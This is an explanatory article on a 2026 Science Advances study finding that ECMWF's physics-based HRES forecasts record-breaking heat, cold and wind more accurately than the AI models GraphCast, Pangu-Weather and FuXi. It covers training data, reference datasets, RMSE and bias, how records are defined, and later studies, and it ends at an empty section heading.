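# How GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi compared with ECMWF's HRES on record-breaking heat, cold and wind

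## The four forecasting models and how their forecasts are checked

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are artificial intelligence (AI) models that forecast global weather. Their developers trained them on about four decades of past weather instead of programming in the physics of the atmosphere. HRES (High RESolution forecast) is the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many meteorologists regard it as the best of its kind. In 2026 four researchers reported that the AI models mostly beat HRES on ordinary weather, but that HRES made smaller errors when heat, cold or wind broke a local record. A record here is a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017.

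The source is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer, Jakob Zscheischler and Sebastian Engelke published in *Science Advances* on 29 April 2026. Zhang (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology) and Engelke (University of Geneva) are statisticians. Fischer (ETH Zurich) and Zscheischler (Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research, Leipzig) work on climate and environmental risk. They posted a preprint on 21 August 2025, titled *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

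The result stood out because the AI models had scored well in earlier tests. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported that GraphCast had smaller errors than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes). The developers of Pangu-Weather and FuXi reported similar results. Zhang and colleagues took existing forecasts from a public archive, rather than running the models themselves, and scored them in a new way. The meaning of their scores therefore depends on how each model works and what the forecasts are compared with.

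### HRES

A physics-based forecast has two stages. In the first, ECMWF estimates the state of the whole atmosphere at the start of the forecast. Observations alone leave large gaps, so ECMWF begins with its own previous forecast for that moment and corrects it with observations from the three hours before and after. The method, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state that best fits the observations across that period. The resulting estimate is called an "analysis", and ECMWF makes a new one every six hours.

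In the second stage, a supercomputer starts from that state and steps forward in time, solving equations on a grid for how air flows and how it gains and loses heat. HRES has used a grid spacing of about 9 km since 2016, with 137 levels from the ground upwards, according to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023). Clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell cannot be calculated directly, so the model estimates their average effect with approximate formulas. This means that even a physics-based model contains a good deal that is not basic physics.

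HRES forecasts that start at 00 and 12 UTC run for 10 days, and those that start at 06 and 18 UTC run for 3.75 days. Each is deterministic, meaning it gives one value per place and time, with no probabilities. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, which is many forecasts from slightly different starting states. ECMWF upgrades the model once or twice a year, so "HRES" refers to a series of versions. Two were in service during 2018 and another two during 2020, the years that Zhang and colleagues tested.

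### ERA5, the training data

The AI models need a long and consistent history of the weather, and all three use ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the weather from 1940 to the present. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a fixed 2016 version of its forecasting system over the historical observations and merging the system's forecasts with those observations, as described above. The ERA5 grid is coarser than that of HRES, with a spacing of 0.25° of latitude and longitude, or roughly 30 km, and has 1,038,240 points around the globe.

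ERA5 is a model's estimate held close to observations. According to Rasp and colleagues, it is good for winds and temperatures high in the atmosphere but less so near the ground, where observations are sparse and small-scale physics matters more. It is worst for rainfall, so Zhang and colleagues left rain out and used only temperature 2 metres above the ground and wind speed at 10 metres.

### GraphCast

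GraphCast, developed by Google DeepMind, uses the current state of the global weather and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. Each state holds 227 numbers per grid point: five surface variables, plus six atmospheric variables at each of 37 levels. GraphCast forecasts further ahead by using its output as input for the next step. A 10-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in under a minute on a single specialised chip.

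GraphCast is a graph neural network, which stores information at points (nodes) and passes it along the links between them.

1. An encoder transfers the weather from the latitude-longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, spaced almost evenly over the globe. A latitude-longitude grid would crowd its points together near the poles.
2. A processor updates every node from the nodes linked to it, sixteen times over.
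3. A decoder transfers the result back to the grid as a change, which the program adds to the current state.

Lam and colleagues built GraphCast's unusual mesh by starting from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and splitting every triangle into four, six times in succession. They kept the long links of the coarser meshes alongside the short links of the finest one, so information can cross an ocean in a few updates while neighbouring nodes still exchange local detail.

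Training adjusts the network's 36.7 million internal numbers until its output is close to the ERA5 values for the same time. Lam and colleagues began with single six-hour steps and gradually lengthened the runs to twelve steps, or three days. Training on single steps alone would not penalise the errors that build up when the network's output becomes its next input.

### Pangu-Weather

Pangu-Weather's developers, at Huawei Cloud, dealt with the same build-up of errors by taking fewer steps. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes four separately trained networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. The program always takes the longest step that fits in the remaining time, so a 56-hour forecast uses two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps. A 7-day forecast needs only 7 steps of 24 hours, compared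 with 28 steps of 6 hours or 168 steps of 1 hour. The team's preprint, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), gives this comparison and reports a test in which errors grew much more slowly with the 24-hour steps.

Forecasts for neighbouring lead times can come from different networks and may not fit together smoothly. Zhang and colleagues mostly used lead times in multiples of 12 hours, so their Pangu-Weather forecasts alternate between those made only with 24-hour steps (day 1, day 2) and those that end with two 6-hour steps (day 1½, day 2½). As a result, some of their curves for this model zigzag.

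Each network takes a single state as input, with four surface variables and five atmospheric variables at 13 levels. It is a transformer, a design that cuts its input into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. Bi and colleagues treated height as a dimension of its own, so the patches are three-dimensional blocks of air. To keep the computation manageable, patches influence one another only within limited windows, which shift from layer to layer so that information can spread. The team also added terms that depend on latitude and height, because a grid cell near the pole covers far less ground than one at the equator, and air at 10 km behaves differently from air at the surface.

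### FuXi

FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, takes two input states and forecasts in six-hour steps, as GraphCast does. Lam and colleagues had found that training over more steps in a row improves a model's forecasts at long lead times but worsens them at short ones. To address this trade-off, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *FuXi*, used three models in sequence. FuXi-Short covers days 0 to 5, FuXi-Medium continues from its output to day 10, and FuXi-Long continues to day 15. Each began as a copy of the one before, and the developers then tuned it for its own five days. HRES forecasts stop at day 10, so a comparison with HRES involves only FuXi-Short and FuXi-Medium.

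All three FuXi models share one architecture, a transformer that works on a compressed version of the global grid. The first layer merges the two input states and groups the grid points into four-by-four patches. The next layer halves the resolution, 48 transformer blocks process the result, and the last layers restore the full grid. Each state has 70 variables, five at the surface and five at each of 13 levels.

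| Model | Input states | Time step | Error minimised in training | Training years (ERA5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 2 | 6 hours | squared | 1979–2017 for the 2018 forecasts, 1979–2019 for the 2020 forecasts |
| Pangu-Weather | 1 | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | absolute | 1979–2017 |
| FuXi | 2 | 6 hours | absolute | 1979–2015 |

Developers also set some years aside for validation, which means checking a model while they are still adjusting it. Chen and colleagues used 2016 and 2017, and Bi and colleagues used 2019, none of which are test years. GraphCast's training period matters more, because the training data for the version behind the 2020 forecasts covered two more years than the period that defines the records. Those data may therefore include some values that count as unprecedented, which would have helped GraphCast if it made any difference.

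### Squared and absolute error

The fourth column of the table gives the error measure used in training. During training, a computer summarizes the mismatch between the forecast and ERA5 as one number and adjusts the network to reduce it. GraphCast's developers squared each error before averaging, while the Pangu-Weather and FuXi teams averaged the sizes of the errors.

Suppose a forecast is wrong by 1 kelvin (K, the same size as a degree Celsius) at one place and by 3 K at another. Its mean absolute error is 2 K and its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 K². If it were wrong by 2 K at both places, the mean absolute error would still be 2 K, but the mean squared error would be 4 K². Training on squared error therefore favours two medium-sized errors over a small and a large one, while training on absolute error treats the two cases the same. When several outcomes are possible, forecasting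 their average (the conditional mean) minimises the expected squared error, and forecasting their median minimises the expected absolute error.

### What counts as the truth

The AI models and HRES need different references for scoring their forecasts. The AI models start from ERA5 and are trained to predict it, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with ERA5. HRES starts from ECMWF's real-time analysis, which differs from ERA5 in resolution, model version and the observations used. If HRES were scored against ERA5, it would therefore have an error at the very start of the forecast. For temperature near the ground, Rasp and colleagues found that part of this difference persists at longer lead times.

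The usual remedy is a data set called HRES-fc0, which Lam and colleagues built from the starting state of every HRES forecast. For example, the 12-hour value of an HRES forecast that starts at 06 UTC is compared with the starting state of the 18 UTC forecast. HRES then has zero error at time zero, just as the AI models have against ERA5. Zhang and colleagues followed this practice, checking HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5. Some values are records in one data set but not in the other, which complicates counting them.

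HRES-fc0 also lacks a correction for surface conditions that ECMWF includes in the official analysis it uses to check its own forecasts. Rasp and colleagues expect this difference to matter mainly for surface temperature in the first steps of a forecast, and advise against reading much into scores at very short lead times.

The starting states also differ in how many later observations they can include. ERA5 is produced after the fact, so its state for 00 or 12 UTC can use observations from up to nine hours later, while the real-time analysis can use only those from the first three. An AI model that starts from ERA5 at those hours therefore has six extra hours of information about the future. Lam and colleagues avoided the problem by starting GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when both data sets include observations from up to three hours later. They found that the extra hours could change GraphCast's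 error by up to 5%. Zhang and colleagues could not do the same, because the archive holds AI forecasts only from 00 and 12 UTC. Their comparison therefore gives the AI models an advantage, which strengthens the evidence that HRES forecasts records better.

### WeatherBench 2 and the operational variants

The archive is WeatherBench 2, which researchers at Google and ECMWF set up to compare AI and physics-based forecasts. It holds forecasts, reference data and the code for computing scores. It had GraphCast forecasts only for 2018 and 2020, and FuXi forecasts only for 2020, so the 2026 study used 2020 as its main test year and 2018 as a check with fewer models. When Rasp and colleagues described the archive in 2023, its Pangu-Weather forecasts ended at 7 days.

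WeatherBench 2 also includes operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. These start from the same real-time state as HRES, because forecasters in daily use can't wait nine hours for the observations that go into ERA5. The Pangu-Weather variant uses the same network with this different input. GraphCast's developers also trained their variant further on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021. That period includes both test years, so this variant was tested on weather that was in its training data.

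Zhang and colleagues ran a second comparison with these operational variants, in which every model starts from the real-time state and is checked against HRES-fc0. This removes both the extra look-ahead and the problem of using two different references. The overlap in GraphCast's training years remains, but it can only make GraphCast's results look better. Rasp and colleagues had found that the operational variants do about as well as the originals on ordinary scores, so changing the starting data does not by itself severely degrade an AI model's forecasts.

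### RMSE and bias

Two measures carry most of the comparison. Root mean square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of a forecast's error, and bias gives its average direction. Let *f* be the forecast value and *o* the reference value for one grid cell and time, and let *w* be a weight for the cell. For a chosen lead time,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum w\,(f-o)^2}{\sum w}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Bias}=\frac{\sum w\,(f-o)}{\sum w}$$

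where the sums run over all the cases under study. The weights correct for the shape of the grid: a cell at 60° latitude covers about half the area of one at the equator, so it counts about half as much. Zhang and colleagues took only land cells outside the Antarctic region, 244,450 in all. Their formulas allow any selection of cases, so they could compute the same score once for a whole year of weather and once for the records alone.

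Both measures are in the units of the variable, kelvin for temperature and metres per second for wind. A negative bias means the forecasts are too low on average. Forecasts that are too mild therefore have a negative bias for heat and wind but a positive bias for cold.

Two forecasts can have the same RMSE and go wrong in quite different ways. Here are made-up temperatures in °C for four places of equal weight:

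| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | RMSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30 | 33 | 36 | 31 | | |
| Forecast A | 28 | 31 | 34 | 29 | 2 K | −2 K |
| Forecast B | 32 | 31 | 38 | 29 | 2 K | 0 K |

Every value in both rows is off by 2 K, so both forecasts have an RMSE of 2 K. Forecast A is too cool everywhere, so adding 2 K to every value would make it perfect. Forecast B is too warm at two places and too cool at the other two, so no single correction would help.

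The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which measures how much the errors scatter around their average. The 4 K² comes entirely from the squared bias in forecast A and entirely from the variance in forecast B.

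## How the study defined and counted records

Zhang and colleagues defined records by comparing each value only with past values for the same place and the same month, which gave them tens of thousands of records in a single year. Few places set an all-time high or low in any given year, so a study of all-time records would have very little data.

They set a separate threshold for each variable, grid cell and calendar month. For heat and wind, it is the highest ERA5 value in that cell and month between 1979 and 2017:

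$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\,\in\,\text{1979–2017},\;t\,\in\,m} x_{s,t}$$

Here *x* is the temperature or wind speed in cell *s* at time *t*, and *m* is the month. A record is any cell and time in the test year for which

$$x_{s,t}>r_{s,m(t)}$$

where *m*(*t*) is the month that contains *t*. For cold, the threshold is the lowest past value, and a record lies below it. Rain has no thresholds, since the study leaves it out.

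The thresholds use ERA5 values at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. For a 31-day month, each threshold is the most extreme of 39 × 31 × 4 = 4,836 values. Since a day's peak often falls between two of those hours, a heat threshold can be a little lower than the highest temperature that occurred.

### One cell worked through

To illustrate the definition, Zhang and colleagues plot a cell in central California, at 37.5°N and 121°W. The numbers below are invented but plausible for that area. Local solar time there is about eight hours behind UTC, so 00 UTC is about 4 p.m. and 12 UTC is about 4 a.m.

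| Time in 2020 (UTC) | Temperature | Highest value for that month, 1979–2017 | Record? | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January, 00:00 | 22.4 °C | 21.6 °C | yes | 0.8 K |
| 10 July, 00:00 | 40.5 °C | 41.2 °C | no | |
| 16 August, 00:00 | 40.1 °C | 39.0 °C | yes | 1.1 K |
| 16 August, 12:00 | 24.0 °C | 39.0 °C | no | |
| 17 August, 00:00 | 40.6 °C | 39.0 °C | yes | 1.6 K |

The January afternoon counts as a record and the July one doesn't, although January's was far cooler. Both August afternoons count, and the second has a margin of 1.6 K rather than 0.5 K because the threshold stays at 39.0 °C after the first. Zhang and colleagues froze the thresholds at the end of 2017 because nobody retrains the AI models during the test year, so a record on one day can't improve a model's forecast for the next.

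The study uses the same list of records for every lead time. For a record set on 17 August, the one-day forecast started on 16 August and the ten-day forecast on 7 August. The errors at different lead times therefore come from forecasts of essentially the same weather.

### The number of records in 2020

ERA5 has 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. These come from the study's 244,450 land cells, each of which is more than half land. The Antarctic region is missing because some of the AI models behaved erratically there. They tested two times a day, 00 and 12 UTC, and 2020 was a leap year, so the number of cell-times is

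$$244{,}450\times 366\times 2 = 178{,}937{,}400$$

Heat records make up 0.09% of these, or about one in 1,100. Wind records make up 0.03% and cold records 0.02%. A model could therefore forecast every record badly and still have a low average error over the whole year.

If the climate were steady and every value independent of the others, a new value would have a 1 in 4,837 chance (about 0.02%) of beating all 4,836 earlier ones. Cold records were close to that rate in 2020, while heat records were more than four times as common. Global warming is probably the main reason, though the weather of a single year also plays a part.

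The heat records include the Siberian heatwave of early 2020 and the August heatwave in the United States. They are spread over all seasons and from the tropics to the far north, but South America, Southeast Asia and Australia have few or none. Much of this gap arises because the main test leaves out early afternoon in these regions, which is around 18 UTC in South America and 06 UTC in Southeast Asia and Australia. The thresholds do include those hours, so a temperature from the night or early morning has to exceed the hottest afternoons of 39 years to count as a record. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with target times of 06 and 18 UTC, in which more records appeared in these regions and HRES again performed best.

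### One heatwave, thousands of records

The counts are large partly because a single event can be counted many times. A grid cell at 45° latitude covers about 550 square kilometres, so a heatwave that broke records across an area of 1,000 by 1,000 km would break them in about 1,800 cells. If it did so every afternoon for five days, it would add about 9,000 heat records, more than 5% of the total for the year.

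These records are far from independent. A model that forecasts a heatwave too cool in one grid cell will probably do the same in neighboring cells and on the next day. The 162,751 heat records may come from many fewer separate weather events, and a few large events could dominate the average.

This dependence matters most for the margins of error. Zhang and colleagues calculated their confidence bands from the number of records, using a formula that is accurate when errors are independent. They got similar bands from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. But a bootstrap also ignores dependence unless it keeps neighbouring cells and days together. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of formula for a later comparison and acknowledged that allowing for dependence would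 most likely widen the bands. The narrow bands in the original study may therefore understate the uncertainty.

To account for repetition in time, Zhang and colleagues ran a check that kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month, so a week of record heat in one place counted once. HRES still did better at almost all lead times. The researchers left repetition across neighbouring cells to future work.

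### Whether a record lies outside the training data

Zhang and colleagues chose the years 1979–2017 to match the AI models' training data. In slides for a talk in May 2026, they presented the records as a way to define the "training domain", the range of conditions that a model has learned from. On this view, forecasting a record requires a model to extrapolate beyond anything in its training data.

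To explain the idea, the study plots the August weather of the California cell as points, with wind speed on one axis and temperature on the other. The boundary around the points from the training years can be either their convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them, or a rectangle whose sides lie at the lowest and highest values of each variable.

The hull fits the data more tightly than the rectangle. Suppose the hottest August hours in the training data were nearly calm, and the strongest wind, 6 m/s, came at 20 °C. A new afternoon with 37 °C and a wind of 5.5 m/s would be outside the hull, because the data contain no such combination. It would still be inside the rectangle, because the data contain higher values of each variable separately. Only points outside the rectangle are records, and these are also outside the hull.

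Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for using the rectangle rather than a hull. First, a hull's faces multiply so quickly as variables are added that it becomes impossible to compute when there are many. Second, they cite an argument by Randall Balestriero and colleagues that, with many variables, almost every new point falls outside the hull of the old ones. A hull test would therefore label nearly all weather as extrapolation and couldn't single out the difficult cases.

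The rectangle has a similar problem when applied to a global model's entire input. In 2020, an average of 222 land cells had a heat record at each tested time (162,751 divided by 732). On a typical day, the global input was therefore outside the rectangle, even for forecasts of places with ordinary weather. The definition makes more sense as a label for a single cell, meaning that the cell has not been this hot in that month before.

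A local record isn't necessarily a value that is new to the model. The January record in the table, 22.4 °C, would be a cool afternoon in July, and the training data for that cell contain thousands of warmer values. GraphCast also applies the same network at every grid point, so what it learns from hot afternoons in one region can affect its forecasts in another. The combination of value, place and season is new, however. GraphCast can take that combination into account because Lam and colleagues included latitude and longitude, local time of day, time of year and incoming sunlight among its inputs. The study's definition of a record doesn't establish whether an unusual combination is as hard for a neural network to forecast as an unprecedented value.

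The monthly definition compares the last days of April, usually the warmest of the month in spring, only with other April days. A warm 30 April can therefore be a record even if the same cell has often been warmer in the first week of May. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing each day with a 31-day window centred on that day. With this window, the number of heat records in 2020 fell from 162,751 to 90,471, and cold records fell from 32,991 to 18,054.

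About 70% of the records under the 31-day definition were also monthly records. Only these roughly 76,000 heat and cold records remain from the original 195,742, so about 60% of the monthly temperature records disappear when the comparison includes days just across the month's boundary. For each record that disappears, the training data already held a value at least as extreme from the same cell, within about two weeks of the same calendar date. The models ranked the same under the stricter definition, so the main result doesn't depend on these cases. But the monthly count overstates how often the weather of 2020 was unprecedented.

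The study froze the record thresholds at 2017 on the grounds that the models had learned nothing from later years, but the version of GraphCast used for the 2020 forecasts trained on data up to 2019. If the California cell had reached 41 °C in August 2019, then 40.6 °C in August 2020 would still count as a record, even though this version had trained on a hotter August value from the same cell. The extra years probably helped GraphCast a little, since Lam and colleagues found that versions trained on more recent data made better forecasts for 2021. The 2018 test avoids the problem because it used a version of GraphCast whose training data stopped at 2017.

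Biegert and colleagues faced the same issue when they applied the monthly definition to 2022. The models they tested included Microsoft's AI model Aurora, trained on data up to 2020, and a version of GraphCast that had also trained on data from after 2017. They thought this was unlikely to have had much effect on their conclusions. None of the AI models had trained on data from 2022.

Zhang and colleagues describe extrapolation as a model's input being far from its training inputs, but they define records by the weather at the target time. Ten days before a heatwave, the weather in that region may be quite normal. At long lead times, the test is therefore more about whether a model can predict an unprecedented value from ordinary weather. At short lead times, the unusual air mass is often already in place when the forecast starts, so the input is more likely to be unusual too.

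### Records in ERA5 and in HRES-fc0

Zhang and colleagues made a new list of records for their second comparison, in which every model starts from ECMWF's real-time state. They compared the 2020 values in HRES-fc0 with the same ERA5 thresholds as before. The new list differs greatly from the first, most of all for wind.

| Records in 2020 | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 | 1.05 |
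| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 | 3.3 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 | 6.3 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that HRES-fc0's finer resolution may be the reason. A coarser grid like that of ERA5 smooths out local extremes such as strong winds over a ridge or very cold air in a valley. Converting HRES-fc0 to the 0.25° grid for the comparison does not remove all of this detail. A value that is fairly normal for HRES-fc0 can therefore be more extreme than any ERA5 value for that cell in 39 years. Many of the additional wind records probably reflect this difference between the data sets rather than exceptional weather.

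The thresholds could not be calculated from HRES-fc0 as well, because no suitable history exists. HRES has run at its present resolution only since 2016, and ECMWF has changed the model repeatedly since then.

Data sets with similar record totals can also disagree on which individual values are records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared individual heat records in the two data sets for 2022. ERA5 had 622,799 and HRES-fc0 had 795,818. Only 317,268 were in both, about half of ERA5's records and 40% of HRES-fc0's. The two shares were higher, at 65% and 75%, for less extreme heat, defined by a threshold that only the hottest 10% of past values exceed.

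These totals are not comparable with those for 2020, because Wessel and colleagues set separate thresholds for each hour of the day, so their records include exceptionally hot nights. In the California example, the 24.0 °C at 4 a.m. on 16 August is far below the monthly threshold of 39.0 °C, but it would be a record under their definition if the highest earlier August value at that hour were 23 °C. They also used 351,848 land cells, over 100,000 more than Zhang and colleagues, apparently because they kept Antarctica.

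Wessel and colleagues found that HRES-fc0 had many more cases of extreme heat in mountains and along coasts, and that these cases were more scattered. Resolution matters in mountains because air temperature falls by roughly 6.5 K for each kilometre of height. If the two models' ground heights in a cell differed by 300 m, their temperatures there would differ by about 2 K, enough to create or remove any record with a smaller margin. On a coast, a coarse grid mixes land and sea, and the sea dampens both heat and cold.

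Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES-fc0 was on average the cooler of the two data sets in 2022 across most of the tropics and in southern and eastern Asia, and the warmer one in some Arctic and northern mid-latitude areas. Such small shifts hardly affect an average error, but they can change a large share of the records because many values lie close to the threshold. Still, the disagreement is less severe than it appears from the overlap of 317,268. Many of the records that appear in only one data set are close to records in the other, on similar days and in nearby cells. Often the same heatwave appears in both data sets, but the exact locations of the records differ.

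The choice of list also subtly affects the scores. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the records from ERA5 but measured the error of HRES at those places and times against HRES-fc0. Both data sets contain errors, and selecting cases in which ERA5 is exceptionally hot tends to pick out those in which it is too hot, so HRES-fc0 will tend to be a little cooler there. They found that HRES-fc0 was cooler than ERA5 for heat records and warmer for cold records. When they selected the records from HRES-fc0 instead, ERA5 was the milder of the two.

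HRES therefore had slightly milder values to match in the main comparison, which may have helped it. The second comparison removes any such advantage by using the same records and reference values for every model, and HRES still had smaller errors. However, its list of wind records is more doubtful than the one in the main comparison.

Both data sets only approximate the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable because it comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model, uses more observations and has a finer grid. Biegert and colleagues point out that it is also closely tied to HRES, which may give HRES a slight advantage. For newer AI models that produce ensembles, the ranking on record heat can depend on which data set is the reference.

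### The extra hours of observations in ERA5

The starting states in the main comparison favour the AI models, because ERA5 at 00 and 12 UTC includes observations from up to nine hours later, while the starting state of HRES includes only three hours of later observations. ECMWF builds ERA5 from 12-hour blocks of observations, which run from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. The states for 00 and 06 UTC both use the block that ends at 09 UTC, which is nine hours after 00 UTC but only three hours after 06 UTC.

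In the main test, all lead times are multiples of 12 hours, so the ERA5 target has the same nine-hour look-ahead as the starting state. This keeps the AI models' input and reference consistent.

The difference is proportionally largest at the shortest lead times. In a forecast from 00 UTC to 12 UTC, the AI model's starting state can include observations made up to three hours before the target time, compared with nine hours for HRES. In a ten-day forecast, the corresponding gaps are 231 and 237 hours. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies that shares three authors with the 2026 paper, also treats the effect as small, particularly at long lead times.

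## Errors by variable and lead time

Across all 2020 weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. But when Zhang and colleagues looked only at record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times.

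Zhang and colleagues published these errors as curves, without a table of values, so the figures here are rough estimates from the axes of their plots. The ranges cover all four models and lead times up to 10 days. Errors run from about 1 to 4 K for all temperatures, 1 to 8 K for heat records and 2 to 10 K for cold records. Wind errors run from about 0.6 to 1.8 m/s in all weather and 1 to 7 m/s for records. At the upper end of these ranges, errors on records are two to four times as large as errors in all weather.

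### Two-day forecasts in numbers

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact values from a later test of the same four models in the same year. It scored forecasts for 2, 5 and 10 days ahead on a 1.5° grid, where one cell covers the area of 36 cells in the original study. Its record thresholds come from 1979–2019, so GraphCast's training data included no years after the period that defines the records. With a coarser grid and different thresholds, the test is not an exact repeat of the original study. Averaging over larger cells also removes small-scale errors, so the ratios between models are more informative than the absolute values.

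The table gives the models' RMSE at a lead time of two days. As in the original study, the records come from ERA5, HRES is scored against HRES-fc0, and the AI models are scored against ERA5.

| | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures (K) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Heat records (K) | 0.87 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Cold records (K) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
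| All winds (m/s) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Wind records (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |

On ordinary weather the models have similar errors, and HRES does slightly better here than in the original study. This is probably partly because the coarse grid hides small features that a detailed model slightly misplaces. Biegert and colleagues tested the models on 2022, using HRES-fc0 as the reference for every model. They found that HRES was marginally more accurate than all the AI models at a lead time of one day, for both temperature and wind. At longer lead times, Aurora had the smallest temperature errors, followed by GraphCast. GraphCast had the smallest squared error for wind at lead times of more than a week.

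For heat records, the AI models' errors at a lead time of two days are 63–70% larger than HRES's. HRES has a smaller error on heat records than on temperature in general, in large part because it was often scored against a value that was easier to match. Of the 7,754 heat records that Van Velthoven and colleagues found in ERA5, only 2,548 were also records in HRES-fc0. In the other two-thirds of cases, HRES was scored against a value below the record.

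A rough correction is to score each model on the records in its own reference dataset. HRES's two-day heat error rises to 1.16 K on the records in HRES-fc0, and the AI models' errors on the ERA5 records are only 23–28% larger than that. This isn't a strict comparison because the two sets of records contain different cases, but it suggests that more than half of the apparent gap came from pairing ERA5's records with HRES-fc0's values.

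Every model makes larger errors on cold records than on heat records, and the AI models also differ more from one another. FuXi's error on cold records is 53% larger than that of HRES, and Pangu-Weather's is 81% larger. These figures are based on only 1,084 cold records, many of them from the same cold spells.

The AI models' errors on wind records are 29–37% larger than those of HRES, a smaller relative gap than for heat or cold. However, wind shows the clearest change in the models' ranking between all cases and records. FuXi has the lowest error of the four models on all winds, but its error on wind records is 29% larger than that of HRES.

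### How the gap changes with lead time

HRES has its largest advantage on records at short lead times. Zhang and colleagues found that it was still generally more accurate beyond five days, but by a smaller margin. They connect this with earlier findings that AI models do relatively better at long lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES was still more accurate on the coarser grid for wind records at 5 and 10 days.

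All the models make smaller errors one day ahead than ten days ahead. For records, the gap between HRES and the AI models is wide at short lead times because HRES's errors shrink more as the lead time shortens. Ayesha Tandon (2026) wrongly concluded from this gap that AI models find the near future harder to forecast than the distant future, in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

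Some narrowing would occur even if the models' ability to forecast records did not change. Suppose the temperature at some place varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 3 K, a heat record is 9 K above normal, and the lead time is so long that no forecast contains useful information. One model always predicts the normal temperature. Another predicts temperatures that vary by a realistic amount but are unrelated to what will happen.

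| | RMSE on all days | RMSE on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts normal | 3 K | 9 K |
| Predicts realistic but unrelated weather | √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 K | √(9² + 3²) ≈ 9.5 K |

At longer lead times, models trained to minimise squared error have less information about the outcome and forecast values closer to the average, whereas HRES keeps producing realistic weather. HRES can therefore lead on records only while its forecasts still contain enough information about them, and its errors should eventually match those of the AI models. Ten days is near the limit of useful forecasts for many extremes, so a smaller gap is expected at that lead time.

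### Scoring every model against one reference

The table of two-day errors uses two references. Van Velthoven and colleagues also scored all four models against ERA5 alone and then against HRES-fc0 alone, keeping the same list of ERA5 records. For temperature, the models' ranking depends entirely on which reference is used.

| Records selected from ERA5, two days ahead | HRES | The three AI models |
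|---|---|---|
| Heat, scored against ERA5 | 2.27 K | 1.42–1.48 K |
| Heat, scored against HRES-fc0 | 0.87 K | 1.40–1.49 K |
| Cold, scored against ERA5 | 2.51 K | 1.91–2.26 K |
| Cold, scored against HRES-fc0 | 1.25 K | 1.69–1.70 K |
| Wind, scored against ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.50–1.60 m/s |
| Wind, scored against HRES-fc0 | 1.16 m/s | 1.43–1.53 m/s |

Each pair of rows scores the same forecasts on the same cases and differs only in the reference data treated as true. On heat records, changing the reference raises the RMSE of HRES from 0.87 to 2.27 K. By the triangle inequality, the RMSE against one reference can't exceed the RMSE against the other plus the root-mean-square difference between the two references. The references must therefore differ by at least 2.27 − 0.87 = 1.40 K on these cases, which is about as large as the AI models' entire error.

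The choice of reference dataset also changes which model has the smaller error when all temperatures are included, not just records. HRES has the smaller error against HRES-fc0 (0.96 K, versus 1.36 K for GraphCast), but GraphCast has the smaller error against ERA5 (0.98 K, versus 1.60 K for HRES).

Each reference dataset favours the models that start from it. Zhang and colleagues' second comparison avoids this problem by starting every model from the real-time state, and HRES still performed best on records. In that comparison, GraphCast's operational version is more useful to compare with HRES than Pangu-Weather's, because it was also trained on HRES-fc0 data, while Pangu-Weather's was trained only on ERA5.

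Biegert and colleagues repeated this kind of test for 2022. They found that HRES generally had the lowest error on observed heat, cold and wind records at every lead time tested, from 1 to 10 days, and Pangu-Weather generally had the highest. This is good evidence that the original finding wasn't just a result of mixing references, although the test still treats HRES-fc0 as the truth, which may slightly favour HRES.

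Measurements from weather stations would help settle the temperature result, and Zhang and colleagues list such a test as future work. The wind result is less affected by this problem. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records at all three lead times that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested. This held with either reference and for records from either data set.

### The robustness checks

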